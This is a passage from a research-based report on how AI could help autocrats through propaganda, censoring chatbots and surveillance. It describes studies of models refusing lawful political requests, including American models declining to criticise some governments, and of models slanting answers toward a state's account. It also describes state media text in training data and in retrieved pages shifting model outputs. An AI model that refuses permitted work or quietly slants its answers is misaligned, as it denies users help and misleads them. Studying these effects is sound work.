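None of the natural experiments tests saturation directly. NTV was a rival to state television, and Russian television in Ukraine competed with Ukrainian channels. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to add government messages in a place that already had little else.

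*How Soft Propaganda Persuades* comes closer, and its results count against the strong version of the argument. In China, where nationalist messages are common, watching emotionally rousing nationalist videos increased anti-foreign sentiment, and the effect was still there in a survey five to seven days later. The videos also made people more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in World War II. So the right message can still move people who have heard many like it. Resentment of Japan may be useful to the Chinese government, but it is not the same as support for it.

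The argument also assumes that people still watch television. The analysis website Re: Russia reports polls in which 87% of Russians named television as one of their usual sources of news in the mid-2010s. By 2020–21, that had fallen to between 63% and 65%, and online sources combined had caught up. A state that loses its television audience has to win people's attention again online, where it has more competition. AI might add more to its persuasion there than on television.

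### Could AI make people trust the propaganda?

Crude propaganda puts people off, so a state could use AI to make it subtler. China has already moved toward subtler propaganda without AI. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe political messages embedded in music, films, games and short videos, and say it is still unclear how well this persuades people.

But better writing may not fix the trust problem. In *Rethinking Propaganda*, Shirikov (2022) argues that Russian state media mainly keep the trust of the regime's supporters, by telling them what they already believe. In an online quiz, about 15,600 Russians judged whether news stories were true. Putin's supporters were more likely to believe a story when Shirikov randomly attributed it to a state outlet than when he attributed it to an independent one. A survey experiment with a nationally representative sample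 of about 1,600 people gave the same result.

The state label stopped helping when the story was critical of Russia or favourable to the West. A ruler who makes his news more balanced to win over sceptics may therefore lose the trust of his supporters. Shirikov also found that many supporters knew state outlets were biased towards the government and trusted them anyway, so they didn't need AI to restore their confidence. Sceptics object to the source, and better-written stories won't change that.

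Even before AI, states had little trouble writing persuasive propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, showed Americans either articles from real covert campaigns, most of them Russian or Iranian, or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. About 24% of people who saw no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and might now write more persuasively than the human propagandists, but the more immediate gain is in quantity. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found that a website with ties to Russia published more articles after it began using AI, and that the articles stayed about as persuasive as before.

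Both studies concern covert propaganda, whose readers didn't know that a state was behind it. Hiding the source gives propaganda an advantage over the state-run evening news, and a government could seek the same advantage at home by influencing what an apparently neutral chatbot says. It would lose most of this advantage if it put its own name on the chatbot.

### A different message for everyone

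Personalising a chatbot's arguments added little in the survey experiments, but it could help an autocrat in a way those experiments didn't test. A television channel has to show loyalists and critics the same broadcast, which produces Shirikov's dilemma. A chatbot can give a loyalist an uncompromising account of a war and tell a critic that mistakes were made.

The ruler would still have to keep loyalists and critics from comparing answers, which is hard when anyone can take a screenshot. Loyalists who saw the softer version might feel betrayed, and critics who saw the harsher one would have proof of bad faith. Tailoring would be safer for minor complaints about hospitals or pensions, where a different answer for each person looks like good service. That would suit an informational autocrat, whose claim to rule rests on competence.

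### Drowning out everyone else

AI could also produce so much material that people stop finding, or stop believing, anything from rival sources. This could work even if the material convinced nobody, so it is closer to censorship than to persuasion.

Before language models could write well, China's government was already fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year, according to an estimate by King, Pan and Roberts (2017). Most of these praised the country or changed the subject, and very few argued with critics. If people could already write that many, a shortage of posts probably wasn't limiting the government. AI would make more difference to a poorer government that can't pay so many people to write.

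On an ordinary day, there may also be little foreign news to drown out, since the students in Beijing ignored it even when they could read it for free. But among the students who had received encouragement, weekly reading time on the *New York Times* site rose 157% above its average when the Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore wealth, appeared in April 2016, and 180% above it when Donald Trump spoke to Taiwan's president that December. If a government could use AI to fill search results with plausible alternative accounts within hours of such a story, it would be doing so while people were looking for information. None of these studies measured how many of those people would still find the original report.

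## Can governments shape what chatbots tell their citizens?

Yes. China does it by law, and other governments that control their news media seem to do it without trying, even with American chatbots. Nobody has yet shown how much the resulting answers change what people in those countries believe.

A government can influence a chatbot's answers by regulating the company that builds the model, filling the web with text that the model learns from, or supplying the pages that the chatbot finds when it searches for an answer. Regulation works only on companies within the government's reach, but the other two methods can affect chatbots built abroad.

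### Regulating the model

China's rules for public chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Before launch, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

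The regulator also checks on companies afterwards. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left mainland China off their lists of supported countries, so most people there will find a domestic chatbot much easier to use.

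In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five foreign models refused less than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

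Pan and Xu can't prove that regulation caused the difference, but two of their findings suggest it played a part. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering in general. Switching from Chinese to English also changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so the language of the training text can't fully explain the gap.

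*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines which political requests models refuse. Each request was for help with a lawful, peaceful political activity, and only the names of the cities and the government changed. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
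|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The requests were otherwise identical, so the setting must have caused the difference.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help organising more often (60%) than requests for help only with expressing an opinion (33%). Even when the organising was in support of the government, they refused 54% of the time. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors behaved similarly, tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that could lead people to organise.

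A chatbot that won't help organise a petition is useful to a ruler whatever its users believe, so its refusal is censorship rather than persuasion. Such censorship also has a drawback for the ruler. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, and Liu and colleagues point out that officials learn from such criticism about grievances they would otherwise miss.

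### From refusing to reframing

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. But the models that Liu and colleagues tested sometimes avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by giving a heavily qualified answer. They did this in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

Newer models may be moving further in this direction. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine downloadable models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They recorded separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that took the government's side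 became more common.

Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, for foreign models as well as Chinese ones. These answers were most common, at 36.5%, when the researchers asked the model to introduce a person or event by name, without a picture.

The four Qwen models differ in size and design, so Yang and colleagues can't say what caused the trend. If it continues, Chinese chatbots will censor less and persuade more. A user who gets a fluent answer about "vocational training centers" in Xinjiang has no obvious reason to look elsewhere.

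### Filling the text a model learns from

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because they learn from text on the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of how this happens, five of them about China.

Researchers in the first study searched CulturaX, an open dataset that developers can use to train models, for state-coordinated news. They compared it with about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found long overlaps with these articles in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so developers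 couldn't filter out most of the state text just by excluding official websites.

AI companies rarely reveal what they train on, so the second study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often.

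In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democracy. Training on other state-controlled news or on general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

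This is the best causal evidence that state media can slant a model, but it probably overstates the effect in ordinary training. The last data a model is trained on tends to influence it most, and this model's training ended with the scripted news. The 80% is also the share of new answers that were more favourable, even if only slightly.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with 53% on questions about other subjects. When an AI judged the answers, the figure was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The researchers found the same pattern in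 the fifth study, which used questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese might be more positive about China even without state control. In the third study, scripted news had a bigger effect than ordinary Chinese text, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation, but that result comes from one small model.

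The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its main language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. However, the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, and it held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison.

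Most of the models in these studies are now out of date, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held, including for GPT-5.5 in a comparison of 38 countries. The newer models also complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than the older ones did.

The researchers have no evidence that governments meant to influence AI models in the past, but they expect governments to try, now that there is an obvious reason to.

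### Small languages and closed news sites

State media should have the most influence on a model in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this by collecting 118 million state-media articles from datasets used to train models. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but recorded which outlets were editorially independent.

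State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in their data, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. About two-fifths of the Uyghur and Belarusian state-media pages came from independent outlets, so not all of this is propaganda. The Chinese figure is low partly because it counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, and Waight and colleagues found that most copies of state-coordinated text are elsewhere.

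The share of English-language state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the sharp rise at the end of that period happened because independent publishers began blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI training, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. When independent broadcasters block these programs to protect their work, they also leave models with less independent news to learn from.

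Li and colleagues got the 93% figure by applying 2025 labels to every year. These labels class American government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of any kind made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025.

### Supplying the pages a chatbot finds

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a government can influence them by publishing a page, without waiting for a company to train a new model. Li and colleagues tested this by asking models 720 questions about which country disputed territories such as Crimea belonged to, sometimes after giving them articles from the claimants' state media.

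Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. State media also tended to make the answers less accurate when judged against Wikipedia. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and source, and rose in 2. When the models read Wikipedia articles instead, accuracy rose in 7 of 8 cases.

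Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate. A chatbot supplied with propaganda from both sides may produce the same wrong answer in every language.

The experiment shows that retrieved pages can change an answer, but all four models are now old, and they had only state media to read. An ordinary web search would usually turn up other sources. The experiment is closer to what a domestic chatbot might do in a country that blocks foreign websites, where most of the pages it can find have already passed the censor.

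### Foreign chatbots as outside information

Foreign chatbots can also help people get around censorship. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. GPT-4o's answers are more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, but someone who switched to it from DeepSeek would still get a more critical account.

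A chatbot might also reach people who ignore foreign news sites, as most of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment did. For instance, a student might come across political information while using a chatbot for homework. Waight and colleagues looked at political requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for help producing text for school or work, 30% were for information or opinions, and 18% were for help with editing, translating or summarising.

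Those people used ChatGPT for political subjects, but they may not have learned anything the censors had hidden. A student writing an essay on Chinese politics for a Chinese school probably has to follow the official line, and a good assistant will help the student do that. The researchers also identified the requests by language, so some may have come from people outside China.

Downloadable models are harder to block than websites because they can run on a person's own computer without an internet connection. But an offline model can't look up recent news, and a Chinese model may still give the government's account. The Qwen models that became more likely to give pro-government answers were all downloadable.

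American models don't always help the government's critics either. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, most of them American, to write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

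Models varied widely around the average. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers about Donald Trump but none of the five about Xi Jinping. The Oversight Board couldn't tell whether the cause was training data, safety training or a deliberate rule. But the other models' refusals were not technically necessary, since some models did not refuse.

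The models were also more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, usually because of the danger. That may be sensible advice, but it could discourage protest without making anyone like the government more. Huang found in an experiment that crude propaganda can have the same effect.

### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs. They also don't show how many people in China or other heavily censored countries ask chatbots about politics. The number of registered services in China shows that people there have many chatbots to choose from, but not what they use them for.

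The closest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed 12 topics with one of six models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The models didn't differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views. This suggests that a Chinese model isn't unusually persuasive on ordinary topics, but the experiment didn't test answers slanted in a government's favour.

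Velez and colleagues tested hidden chatbot bias on Americans and found that it moved their views more when they were already discussing the subject, as someone asking about their own president would be. But those Americans were free to read other views, and they hadn't spent years hearing the same position on television.

How much a slanted answer matters also depends on what the person would otherwise have read. Someone in China who asks a domestic chatbot about Xinjiang might otherwise have used Baidu, a search engine that is also censored, and learned much the same thing. A slanted answer could matter more to someone in Turkmenistan who asks ChatGPT in Turkmen because they expect a foreign company to be independent of their government. They could not easily know that the same question in English might get a more critical answer.

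## Does AI surveillance keep rulers in power without persuading anyone?

AI surveillance probably helps rulers stay in power. In China, facial recognition seems to have made local unrest less likely without changing anyone's opinion of the government. But the estimates are imprecise and cover small local incidents, not attempts to remove the leadership. People have also protested in some of the most closely watched cities in the world.

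### How one person can stop a protest

People deciding whether to protest look at how many others are already protesting. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

If 100 people in a square each need a different number of others to be chanting before they join, from 0 to 99, all of them will end up chanting. The person who needs no others starts, the person who needs one joins, then the person who needs two, and so on. But if a new camera worries the person who needed one, and she decides to wait for three, the first person chants alone because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Everyone thinks the same of the ruler as before, and only one person has changed how many others she waits for.

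Granovetter used nearly the same example to warn against guessing people's views from what a crowd does. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

An election can also depend on very few people, but it matters less who they are. The result in Florida in 2000 would have been reversed if any 269 of George W. Bush's voters there had switched to Al Gore. In the square, worrying one person can stop almost the whole protest, but only if that person would have been among the first to join. If the camera had worried the person with a threshold of 80 instead, 80 people would still have protested. Adding two to the threshold of a person picked at random would, on average, leave a protest of about 50. A campaign can therefore gain from persuading almost any voter, while a ruler gains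 most from finding the few people who would go first or second. Campaigns can also use polls to estimate a flip probability, but nobody can poll the thresholds in a square.

The example makes protests look more fragile than they are, because it has only one person at each threshold. With three people at each, making one of them more cautious would change nothing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the model less sensitive to such small changes. Somebody may join on impulse and take the cautious person's place.

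Facial recognition could also raise thresholds throughout a crowd. Granovetter assumed that rioting gets safer as a crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. If they can arrest 50 people on the spot, each person's risk of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 100 and one in 200 in a crowd of 10,000. If cameras can identify most of the crowd and officers can visit them over the following weeks, being in a large crowd offers much less protection.

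### People who hide what they think

Kuran (1989) added in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. The more someone dislikes the government, the smaller the opposition needs to be before they join it.

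Successful propaganda makes a person dislike the government less, so supporting it in public takes less pretending. Surveillance keeps the person pretending by making open opposition more dangerous. Both raise the person's threshold for open opposition, but surveillance does so only while the person believes that the police are watching and will act.

A ruler who relies on fear can't tell from quiet streets how many people would join a protest once it began, which is why revolutions can surprise everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

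### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of AI surveillance's effect on unrest. It combines data on almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One required a company to supply a city police department in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

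Police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) rose by one standard deviation, its public security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

Because unrest prompts police to buy facial recognition, simply comparing places that have a lot of it with places that have little could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues needed a cause of unrest that the police couldn't influence, so they used the weather. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, for combinations that predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking account of unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured protest had less effect on unrest where the police had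 already bought more facial recognition.

| What the government had already bought (one standard deviation more) | Cut in the effect of protest-favouring weather | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for public security | 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Facial recognition for public security, combined with cameras | 62% | 13% to 111% |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies | 5% | −2% to 11% |

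The intervals come from the published standard errors and leave out any uncertainty in the effect of the weather. Beraja and colleagues describe the first two results as cuts of one quarter and one half. The first narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but reaches it when they control for local income, population and government revenue together. So the technology probably reduces unrest, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

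Purchases by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks (third row) made no clear difference, so the result doesn't just reflect some local governments being better run or keener on technology. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest either, which suggests that the ability to identify people matters more than the sight of a camera.

In average weather, a prefecture had more unrest when its combined stock of facial recognition and cameras was larger. Unrest may lead the police to buy more of this technology, but this correlation makes the technology's overall effect less certain than its effect in weather that favours protest.

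The measure of unrest is also rough. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as of a boycott. The results were similar for all three kinds. An incident counted only if a news outlet reported it. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly tolerate reports of local unrest, and they found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government. Still, if surveillance frightened witnesses out of talking to journalists, some of the apparent fall in unrest would be a fall in reporting.

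Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Insiders are a greater danger to most dictators than protests are. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about one in ten. Street cameras offer little protection against a plot by generals, although a ruler can also monitor the generals' phones.

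### Arresting opponents instead of buying off the public

Chinese police were tracking people digitally before facial recognition became common. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, which connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a train to Beijing, the system alerts local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

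In Xu's account, frightened citizens hide their views, so the ruler can't tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints. The ruler can spend money on welfare and public services for everyone, so that moderate critics don't join the committed opponents. If surveillance can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

The evidence fits this account. About 40 prefectures completed the first phase of the project by 2005, before the other 280. Their county governments then increased public security spending by an extra 3.6% to 11.6% compared with the others, depending on the estimation method. In a later phase, counties that received new camera systems early had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in places with more surveillance.

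By 2017, the gap in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. Both explanations fit the data, so the gap may have closed because surveillance had succeeded or because it was failing.

AI could make this kind of repression more precise, which matters because committed opponents are rare. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 of a region's 10 million people would organise a protest. A system that detects 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces a list of about 101,000 names, fewer than 1 in 100 of them organisers. Police who act on that list will mostly punish people who had no plans to protest, and may turn some of them into opponents. If the system wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, the list shrinks to about 1,950 names, almost half of them organisers,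 which could make targeted arrests practical.

Digital surveillance may also provoke less anger than human informers. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises later research by Xu, which found that both kinds of surveillance deter people from taking part in politics. Xu argues that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people more obedient in everyday life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider how likely punishment is.

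### Selling surveillance to other governments

"AI-tocracy" refers to a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocratic government and that government's purchases improve the AI. Facial-recognition companies that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became more likely to sell abroad.

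*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries did, partly because they are richer. But China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. These countries were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy China's surveillance AI, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such pattern.

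Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, when their elections also tended to become less fair. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that some rulers buy the technology as part of a wider effort to tighten control. The pattern doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who already plans to harass the opposition has good reason to buy cameras. The study also didn't measure whether the imported systems reduced protest, as those used within China seem to have done. An importer may lack the population databases and trained officers that make such a system useful.

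### Language models that read for the police

Facial recognition identifies people once they have turned up somewhere, whereas governments can use language models to analyze what people write beforehand, and far more of it than human officers could read. How much governments use language models this way is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from procurement documents, job advertisements and careless users.

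In *The party’s AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined such documents for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned posts within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, which need them to comply with the law. The sellers therefore compete to make censorship cheaper, and the government doesn't have to build all the tools itself.

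AI hasn't replaced human censors, though. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements. They expect better technology to reduce that need.

Language models may add most to surveillance in minority languages, which few officers can read. The Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, systems to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, video and audio, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough at these languages, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers, so the state is paying for the work. The scarcity of Uyghur text lets state media influence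 a model's answers in Uyghur, but it also makes the model harder for police to use on Uyghur speakers.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that seemed to be developing tools for large-scale monitoring of social media. One user, possibly in China, asked for help with project plans and promotional material for a "social media listening" tool, supposedly for a government client. These users typically asked ChatGPT to help design or promote such tools, not to do the monitoring itself. OpenAI called its evidence a "limited snapshot". The monitoring presumably runs on other models, so the bans may inconvenience the developers without stopping them.

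Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI inferred from the reports that Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. This is evidence of the scale of the effort but doesn't show how well it worked.

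### Protests under heavy surveillance

In November 2022, after almost three years of strict Covid controls, a fire in an apartment block killed at least ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many people blamed the lockdown for trapping the residents. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, although Xinjiang was probably the most heavily monitored region in China. Within days, people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. The police later tracked down many of them, reportedly using phone-location data and cameras. In early December, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

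Surveillance therefore failed to prevent China's largest wave of political protest in decades, though it may have helped the police end it quickly. In terms of the threshold model, it may have failed because people all over the country had lived under the same rules and seen the same videos of the fire, so many people's thresholds fell at once. Making a few people more cautious can stop a protest when each person will join only after others have, but it won't stop one when thousands are willing to go first.

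The study of Chinese facial recognition measured unrest linked to changes in the weather. Those changes are tiny shocks compared with a national crisis, when a ruler is most likely to fall, so the study's estimates can't show what the technology does in such a crisis.

Iran's protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody in September 2022 lasted for months. The government monitored phones and had already announced plans to use facial recognition against women who broke the dress code. It suppressed the protests with shootings, mass arrests and executions. The police may have used surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but the government still needed forces willing to shoot protesters.

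### Can rulers trust what AI tells them?

Xu expects surveillance to ease the ruler's information problem, but Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could make it worse. In a democracy, leaders can learn that a policy is failing from elections, courts and a free press. An autocrat who has silenced these sources may turn to AI instead, but the AI learns from data that fear and censorship have distorted. The ruler then acts on its answers, and those actions distort the next round of data.

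Suppose censors delete complaints about a food shortage in one province. A system that measures public mood from social media then shows no discontent there, so the government sends food elsewhere. The shortage gets worse and people complain more, but the censors delete those complaints too, so the system still shows no discontent. A more powerful model trained on the same posts would make the same mistake, and its explanation might be more convincing.

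People can add to the distortion, because those who know that software scans their messages have more reason to write what the government wants to read. Officials also have reasons to flatter the ruler, and a chatbot that edits their status reports can help them disguise bad news. Rulers can also misjudge the public without AI, as Hungary's Fidesz did with its voters.

This argument is more convincing for some uses of AI than for others. Police can use cameras to identify someone at a protest without knowing what she thinks, and they can check whether the system got the right person. A claim that 80% of a province supports the government is harder to check. AI may therefore help a ruler arrest known opponents without helping him understand why people oppose him. Neither Xu's study nor the work on facial recognition tested whether rulers came to understand their citizens better.

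### Do surveillance and persuasion work better together?

Surveillance and propaganda can replace or reinforce each other, depending on how close a protest is to spreading. In the original square, the camera can stop the protest by deterring the person with a threshold of 1, and propaganda can stop it by persuading her that the ruler deserves support. Once the camera has worked, propaganda adds nothing. But if two people have a threshold of 1, deterring or persuading only one of them isn't enough, because the other still joins and the protest spreads to everyone. If the camera deters one and propaganda persuades the other, the protest stops at one person.

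If the model is right, persuasion should therefore add the least where surveillance alone is enough to prevent protest, and more where surveillance falls slightly short. None of these studies tested this prediction, because none varied both surveillance and persuasion.

The same people sometimes work on both propaganda and surveillance. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons criticising American technology policy, and to help design systems for monitoring social media. In the February case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), the tactics included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts, presumably to get them removed. An operator who builds a network of fake accounts to spread propaganda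 can also use it to silence critics, even if nobody believes the propaganda.

Surveillance could help persuasion by showing a government which complaints to answer. It probably helps less with tailoring the answer to each person, since personal details added little to a chatbot's effect in the survey experiments. It could also make persuasion harder, because people who think the police can read their chatbot conversations may avoid politics altogether, leaving the chatbot fewer chances to persuade them.

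Officials who try to persuade people online also have to let them reply. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* describes research in which social media users creatively mocked official persuasion. Surveillance can frighten users into silence, but then officials no longer learn which messages people find ridiculous.

The clearest evidence that surveillance replaces another way of keeping power is Xu's finding that governments with better surveillance increased welfare spending more slowly. But welfare buys support rather than changing minds through argument, so the finding doesn't show that surveillance replaces persuasion. Slower welfare growth may have left citizens with more to complain about, which could make rulers need propaganda more than before.

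## Does AI matter most in countries between democracy and autocracy?

In theory, AI persuasion should do the most harm in hybrid regimes, where the opposition can still win but the ruling party has tilted the contest. The clearest test so far, Hungary's April 2026 election, doesn't support this. The ruling party lost by almost 15 percentage points after a campaign full of AI-generated propaganda. But the defeat had many causes, and we can't conclude much from it about a closer race.

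### Why the effect might peak in the middle

Voters can still remove the ruler of a hybrid regime, so persuading them can change who governs. The ruling party also controls enough of the media to reach most of the country, and if it wins, it can use the next term to make itself harder to remove. The winner in a secure democracy usually can't do that, and voters in a closed autocracy can't remove the ruler.

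Corvia is a third invented country, a hybrid regime to compare with democratic Arden and autocratic Belmar. The Corvian ruling party's chatbot reaches 30% of voters and persuades 1 in 100 of them to switch to the party, which moves the margin by 0.6 points. If the forecast is the same as in Arden, that shift has about a 6% chance of deciding an even race. Suppose a quarter of such wins let the party turn Corvia into another Belmar, causing 160 units of harm, and the rest do no lasting damage. The average harm per win is then 40 units, and the expected harm is 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 units, fifteen times the figure for either of the other countries.

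This assumes the ruler accepts a narrow defeat. A ruler with a friendly election commission or court may be able to reverse one, and then he doesn't need persuasion to win. If he could overturn nine in ten narrow defeats, AI would change who governs in only 0.6% of elections, and the expected harm would fall to 0.24. So AI persuasion should be most dangerous where the government controls the news but not the vote count.

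A persuasion rate of one in 100 may also be too high for Corvia, because the ruling party's audience has already heard most of the party's messages.

### What counts as close in a tilted system

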